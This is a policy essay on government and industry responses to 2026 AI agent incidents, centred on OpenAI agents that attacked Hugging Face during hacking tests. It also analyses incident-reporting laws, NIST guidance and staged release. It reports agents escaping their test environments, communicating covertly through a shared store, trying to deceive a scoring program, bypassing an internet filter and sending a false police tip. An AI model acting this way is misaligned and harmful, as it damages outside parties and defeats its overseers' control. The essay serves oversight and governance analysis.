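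There is some evidence that governments are more likely to act on a warning when people have prepared for it. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist, compared how the US Congress responded to different kinds of disaster. An organised community of engineers and scientists used each earthquake to argue for safer buildings. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief. But preparation can also mislead. The officials behind the swine flu vaccinations of 1976 had spent their careers preparing for another epidemic like that of 1918, which is partly why so few cases convinced them that one was coming. Similarly, a public that expects an AI catastrophe may recognise a real precursor sooner, but may also mistake other incidents for one.

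### Washington after the Hugging Face attack

The first responses were appeals to AI companies. On 4 September, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who had each written a state AI safety law, called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot to us all". According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), they asked the leading developers to negotiate a Mutually Agreed Pacing framework that outsiders would verify. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not want the framework to replace legislation.

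At the end of September, AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. President Trump described it as "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

On 3 December, officials and companies set dates for action under the accord. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls a month later, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A committee of each company's board "will aim" to review compliance by 31 January 2027. The dates will make broken promises easier to notice, but the announcement mentioned no penalty for them.

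The Senate held a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety research group Apollo Research, told the senators, "These are our warning shots" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The senators mostly accepted that there was a problem but, as Krishnan reported, the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, worried that China would not slow down if the United States did. Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let AI agents operate without controls.

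Republican senator Josh Hawley wanted developers to pay for damage their products cause. He and Democratic senator Chris Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend an existing law against computer hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would cover anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions.

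The bill addresses a gap in criminal law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that criminal laws usually require proof of what a person intended, which is hard to provide when the agent chose the target. If the bill had been law in July, OpenAI could hardly have claimed not to know what its agents could do, since it was testing their hacking ability. The dispute would have been about whether its precautions were reasonable.

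Trump created a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, using his new name for AI, and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. He told it to consult groups ranging from AI companies to religious organisations (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It has 120 days, until February 2027, to send him recommendations. The Force told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 16 October 2026), but on 17 October Clayton was still only considering making this a legal requirement (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). In November, the Justice Department set up a separate task force aimed mainly at foreign agents, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI. That focus is not a very good fit for cases where an AI agent breaks into a company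 during its developer's own tests.

| Response | Date in 2026 | Does it bind AI companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Call for a pacing framework | 4 September | No |
| White House accord | Late September | No, it is voluntary |
| Senate hearing | 30 September | No |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | About 1 October | Only if it becomes law |
| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October | No, its task is to advise the president |

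Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law at the start of December, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring listed bills proposed for the next Congress, including a duty to maintain an off switch, a ban on superintelligence, and the AI Agent Accountability Act.

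In Kingdon's terms, the attack and the incidents that followed gave Washington a recognised problem, and it already had plenty of solutions, perhaps too many, with no agreement on which to choose. The main obstacle was politics. Trump opposed new regulation, and even supporters of a federal law disagreed about whether it should override stricter state laws. In the elections of 3 November, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. If Trump vetoed an AI bill that every Democrat supported, an override would still need the votes of 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republicans in the House.

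The attack fell even further short of the conditions for an international agreement. Its cause was unusually clear because the agents had left a written record. But it did little damage outside one company, the largest AI powers are rivals, and no AI body has anything like the standing the IAEA had in 1986.

### What did the attack change?

The attack clearly caused some of these events. The three state legislators said they were responding to it. An advocacy group also responded to it by suing OpenAI in September under California's computer access law, seeking a court order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The attack was also the main example at the Senate hearing, and it probably explains why Hawley and Murphy's bill focuses on hacking.

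The FRONTIER Act, the most developed federal proposal, seems not to have begun as a response to the attack. It would require safety measures, audits and incident reports from developers of the largest models. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) dates its introduction to 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, but its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had released a draft seven weeks earlier, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The attack may have helped to change the bill later. In November Trahan was rewriting it to expand incident reporting and to let stronger state laws survive, but her party had won the elections by then, which may also explain the changes.

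California and New York had passed their AI safety laws in 2025, so the attack cannot have caused those either. The Super Intelligence Force followed several incidents, and Clayton cited the visa applications that Anthropic's models submitted to justify mandatory reporting. The White House accord followed a summer in which several companies disclosed failures and elections were approaching, so we cannot know whether the companies would have signed it without the attack.

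The attack's effect on public opinion is even harder to determine. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. On the same day, according to Crowell & Moring, voters approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, which people oppose largely because of the electricity and water they use. Because the poll combined AI and data centres in one question, its results can't separate voters who feared AI agents from those who were worried about their electricity bills.

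## Which rules would let early AI harms be acted on before wide deployment?

No law in force in 2026 clearly required OpenAI to stop its test when a monitoring tool flagged the agents on 27 June. For a warning like that to prevent harm, somebody has to detect the failure, report it to people outside the company, investigate the cause, decide whether to stop, and fix the fault. Lawmakers have focused on reporting, which does little good if the company notices the failure months late or if nobody can order a halt.

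### Detection

AI developers mostly rely on their own monitoring, which has often been slow. Anthropic took 72 days to notice a false murder tip that one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into private files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI did not notice until August. Google took roughly four months to confirm a break-in by its Gemini model, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security company executive.

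Buying more of the usual security software may not help much. At a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, participants warned that ordinary monitoring of networks and user accounts may miss an agent's unauthorised actions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also found incidents hard to reproduce, because an AI system can respond differently under similar conditions. Researchers can rerun an incident from a given point only if the developer saved the system's state at that point.

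California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally, and to send the state regular summaries of their internal assessments. The law sets no minimum standard for monitoring, so a developer that watches its agents closely will have more to report than one that doesn't.

Outsiders can detect failures too. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and TechRadar's contributor points out that a victim's logs are evidence that the agent didn't write. In August 2026 the European Union's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, opened an anonymous channel for insiders and another for businesses that build products on others' models. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the complaints tool for everyone else does not cover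 the duties of general-purpose model developers. A company in Hugging Face's position therefore seems to have no dedicated way to report breaches of those duties.

### What developers have to report

The United States has no general federal duty to report dangerous AI behaviour. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists older rules that sometimes apply. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. If a model does something alarming in a test that involves neither kind of incident, its developer may have no clear duty to tell anybody.

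Three states and the EU have gone further. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds that New York and Illinois adopted essentially California's definition of an incident but set a shorter deadline for reporting one.

| Law | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with a model's parameters, catastrophic harm, and some deception of the developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | January 2026 |
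| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Essentially the same | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Essentially the same | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the law presumes to be those above 10²⁵ operations | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 |

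The "operations" are the individual calculations a computer performs while training the model.

The attack on Hugging Face fits none of these definitions well. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but California law counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures somebody. Catastrophic harm means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents tried to deceive a scoring program in a test designed to elicit hacking rather than deception, so a lawyer could argue that they qualify. But OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether the risk of catastrophe had risen. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI break-out so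 far has clearly met the standard.

New York's legislature passed a wider bill in June 2025. It also covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, and the critical failure of a developer's controls, if either gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. That bill would have fit the attack much better, but the governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's.

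The European definition also requires a serious result, and the attack killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure. The European Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines aren't binding. The Act's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives companies five days to file a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. The EU definition is wider than California's in one way, because it includes a single death that an AI system indirectly caused. It could therefore cover a chatbot user's suicide if someone established the connection.

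A shorter deadline reduces only the delay after a company discovers an incident, because that is usually when the deadline starts to run. If a 72-hour rule had covered the Medicare incident, Australia would have heard about it in August instead of mid-September. But even if Anthropic had told the Philadelphia police about the false tip as soon as it found out, they would have heard 72 days late. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives companies a reason not to look hard for incidents.

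### Europe's first inquiry

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their models' break-ins before telling the public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, some about safety, security and outside evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It did not name the recipients.

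By mid-October it was publicly known that the Commission had found the two companies' voluntary accounts insufficient and was demanding more. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the Commission had only asked for information and had not found a violation, though some news outlets called this an investigation. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the models itself. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

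The companies may never have to pay, because the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale. Some lawyers think this exemption covers both companies' incidents. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market. This seems sensible as policy, since the attack reached Hugging Face's real servers even though the attacker was being tested. It is uncertain whether a court would read the exemption that way.

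### Control incidents and near misses

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. This voluntary guidance sets out ten practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents.

The guidance defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and those actions compromise either the operator's limits on the task or the means of human oversight. An incident can qualify without harming any outsider. A *control near miss* creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but does not become one. If an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, the guidance treats the agent as having followed instructions and the event as an ordinary cybersecurity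 problem.

These definitions would have caught the events at OpenAI much earlier than California's does:

| Event in 2026 | California's law | Federal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May: an agent tries to reach the internet and fails | Not covered | Near miss |
| 26 May: agents have reached the internet, and one is using a message board | Not covered | Probably a control incident |
| 11–13 July: agents attack Hugging Face | Probably not covered | Control incident |

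The guidance calls for companies to report voluntarily to NIST and the NSA after meeting any legal duties. It also addresses several weaknesses the attack exposed. For example, it recommends letting agents communicate only through intended channels and giving each run its own temporary infrastructure, whereas OpenAI's agents had a shared store. It also recommends that both humans and models from a different family check the key facts of an incident. METR had to rely on one of the two models involved in the attack.

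Requiring companies to report every near miss could overwhelm officials. Suppose one company's agents handle 100 million tasks a day and cross a boundary once in every million. The company would have to file 36,500 reports a year. American nuclear plants filed 165 in 2024, and only ten events that year turned out to be precursors. A severity scale would help by letting companies report the worst events individually and send only totals for the rest. The October guidance lists such a scale as future work. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to revise its general incident-response guidance for AI.

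### Small firms and open models

Laws that apply only above a certain amount of computing power spare most small companies the paperwork, but they also miss some dangerous systems. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that openly available models running on ordinary local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that New York should judge risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can control. They also want reports from the whole supply chain, because the developer of an open-weight model usually can't see what happens after people download it.

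This would catch more, but a three-person company selling a booking agent could have the same duties as OpenAI. It would be fairer to ask small firms to report only actual harm, on a short form. Matias and Zhang also want reporting to be cheaper, because the New York law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

Pesticide monitoring offers a model for collecting scattered reports of harm. American officials learn about poisonings from farm workers, doctors, hospitals, laboratories and poison control centres, because no manufacturer sees all the harm its product does. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by researchers at the think tanks RAND and GovAI, suggests that AI may need an equally wide network. It would be most useful for harm to chatbot users, which a doctor or teacher may notice before the developer does.

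### Australia decides to legislate

OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare incident in September 2026 by emailing a public inbox. It later apologised and admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct consequences minor, and investigators found no sign that the agent had obtained citizens' personal data. The agent also broke no existing Australian law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

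In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. It plans mandatory safety standards and a new regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents rapidly or for refusing independent checks of their models. The country's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Officials will also consider making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps that would have prevented its model from causing harm.

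Much of this is still undecided. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* says that the review only asked the government to consider compulsory reporting, though HeadTopics treats mandatory standards as settled. Nobody has announced a deadline for reports, and the government has not published the full review. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find enough people able to test the models.

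The most promising proposal is to give companies some protection from penalties if they report in time. This would give them an incentive to report, which the American state laws mostly don't provide. The protection should not cover the harm itself, though, or a company could attack someone's servers and escape the consequences by reporting it promptly.

### Investigating without blame

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

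The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA took over running it in 1976. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing them. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the event was a crime or an accident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* calls this scheme the gold standard for voluntary reporting, and credits much of its success to NASA not being an airline regulator.

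The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes but has no power to regulate or punish. The airline and the manufacturer usually take part alongside the Federal Aviation Administration, partly because taking part gives them access to information about the accident. Federal law bars people who sue for damages from using the Board's final report as evidence. They can still use the underlying facts, such as the condition of the wreckage, and victims' families often win compensation.

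AI companies have no such protection, and a candid report could be used against them in court. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that the details engineers most need, such as what failed and what the staff knew at the time, are also the ones a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. Under the proposed AI Agent Accountability Act, a developer could be liable if it had reason to know that its agent could hack, and a near-miss report from May would be strong evidence that it did.

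The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the October guidance does not mention legal privilege, the rule that keeps some communications with lawyers out of court, and advises companies to run investigations under their lawyers' direction where appropriate. This may protect the company, but it also gives the company a strong reason not to share the privileged report with other developers.

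The RAND and GovAI researchers suggest that governments may need several reporting systems, each with one purpose, because a voluntary system for learning from failures works badly if the people who use it fear a fine. A regulator could receive compulsory reports of serious harm, while an agency without the power to punish could collect reports of near misses. According to Hoefer, GovAI has also recommended extending reporting rules to near misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports. NIST could plausibly take NASA's role in aviation reporting, since it doesn't regulate AI companies, but voluntary guidance can't give anyone immunity.

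Confidential reporting and independent investigation are harder in AI than in aviation. NASA can keep a pilot's report anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. Only a few companies run the most advanced AI agents, so anyone who read about a thousand of them attacking a model-hosting company would know whose they were. An AI developer also controls nearly all the evidence. The NTSB can demand records and take as long as it needs, but METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and a list of questions that OpenAI had agreed to.

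A reasonable compromise would be to protect a company's analysis of an incident but not the underlying facts. Courts would not admit the company's after-action report as evidence against it, but victims could obtain the agents' logs, which the company would have to preserve, as the October guidance recommends. Wilbur Tennant's lawyer won by obtaining DuPont's files, so a rule that sealed everything would have kept Parkersburg's residents from learning about the pollution for longer.

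### Deciding when to stop

Staged release limits how many people a hidden fault can reach by giving a system to progressively larger groups of users, with a check between stages. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks without a serious failure. By the rule of three, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, so a second stage of 10,000 tasks could produce about 30 failures. If the second stage also has no serious failures, the possible rate falls to 3 in 10,000, and a third stage of 100,000 tasks could again produce about 30. In general, a stage *k* times as large as the last failure-free one could produce up to about 3*k* failures.

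A developer can therefore set the risk by choosing how fast to grow. Going from 1,000 tasks to 100 million takes five tenfold steps, or 17 doublings if each doubling has a limit of about six failures. If every check takes a week, doubling takes 12 weeks longer. But staging works only when failures appear quickly and somebody notices them. It would not reveal that a chatbot makes people lonelier over several years. It also can't limit the release of an open-weight model, because everybody gets access to the published parameters at once.

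It would not have helped Hugging Face either, because OpenAI had not released the agents that attacked it. Checks have to start before a company gives a new model access to the company's own systems. The October guidance recommends that companies assess the risk before each set of training runs or tests, and go ahead only if their leaders accept it.

Developers should also decide in advance which results would make them stop. A written threshold would have made it harder for OpenAI to release the flattering ChatGPT update despite its testers' doubts, or to let its test continue after the alert of 27 June. The guidance proposes a policy that specifies how to respond to particular events, with software that enforces it automatically. However, people can only write rules for events they have imagined.

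OpenAI had a threshold for hacking ability, but crossing it led to tighter restrictions on access, not a halt. On 1 September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, Axios reported. Two days later the company began releasing the model to selected customers, keeping the most powerful hacking features for a small group of testers.

Companies stopped work several times in 2026, mostly because of their models' behaviour. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the training it used to prepare models for release, and a longer hold, which ended on 28 August, on its largest planned run. On 20 September an agent in training got past an internet filter and queried an outside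 chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

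Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of acting on an early failure, since the company found the problem in its own tests and acted before the public had the model. Both cases show that companies can stop work even in fierce competition, but each company chose for itself what to stop, for how long, and what would count as fixed.

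A company can drop a voluntary commitment when keeping it becomes a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic had promised to pause development of its models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped this pledge in February and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace. That could be true, but every company can say the same about its rivals, and if they all act on it, none will stop. Anthropic's pause in August does not settle whether voluntary commitments will hold, since going without some training environments for several weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead.

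A rule that binds every developer in a market would remove part of this problem. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, thinks competition may push companies to sell products they have not tested enough. She also thinks a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not sell it. The AI Act lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, wherever the developer is based, while SB 53 gives Californian officials no such power. But the EU can only close its own market, so a foreign rival that sells nothing there could continue training.

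### Correction

In early July, for example, OpenAI replaced the shared store as a repair and resumed its tests before its leaders understood that the agents were using it to communicate. Four days later, the agents were inside Hugging Face's servers.

If OpenAI had followed the October guidance, it would have had to do more before a restart. Under the guidance, a company should rebuild from versions it has verified, confirm that its monitors and shutdown controls work, replay the original incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it, and write down what risk remains. The company itself still decides whether it has passed these checks. For failures during training, the guidance recommends repairs that neither reward the behaviour again nor make it harder to detect later, which addresses the danger of training away only the visible symptom.

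The repair then has to reach every system with the same fault. When a type of aircraft has a dangerous defect, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which requires every American operator of that type to fix it by a set date. No American agency can do this for AI. After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic chose to search its own records and found three more break-ins. A similar directive for AI would have required every frontier developer to search at the same time, and might have uncovered Google's break-in earlier.
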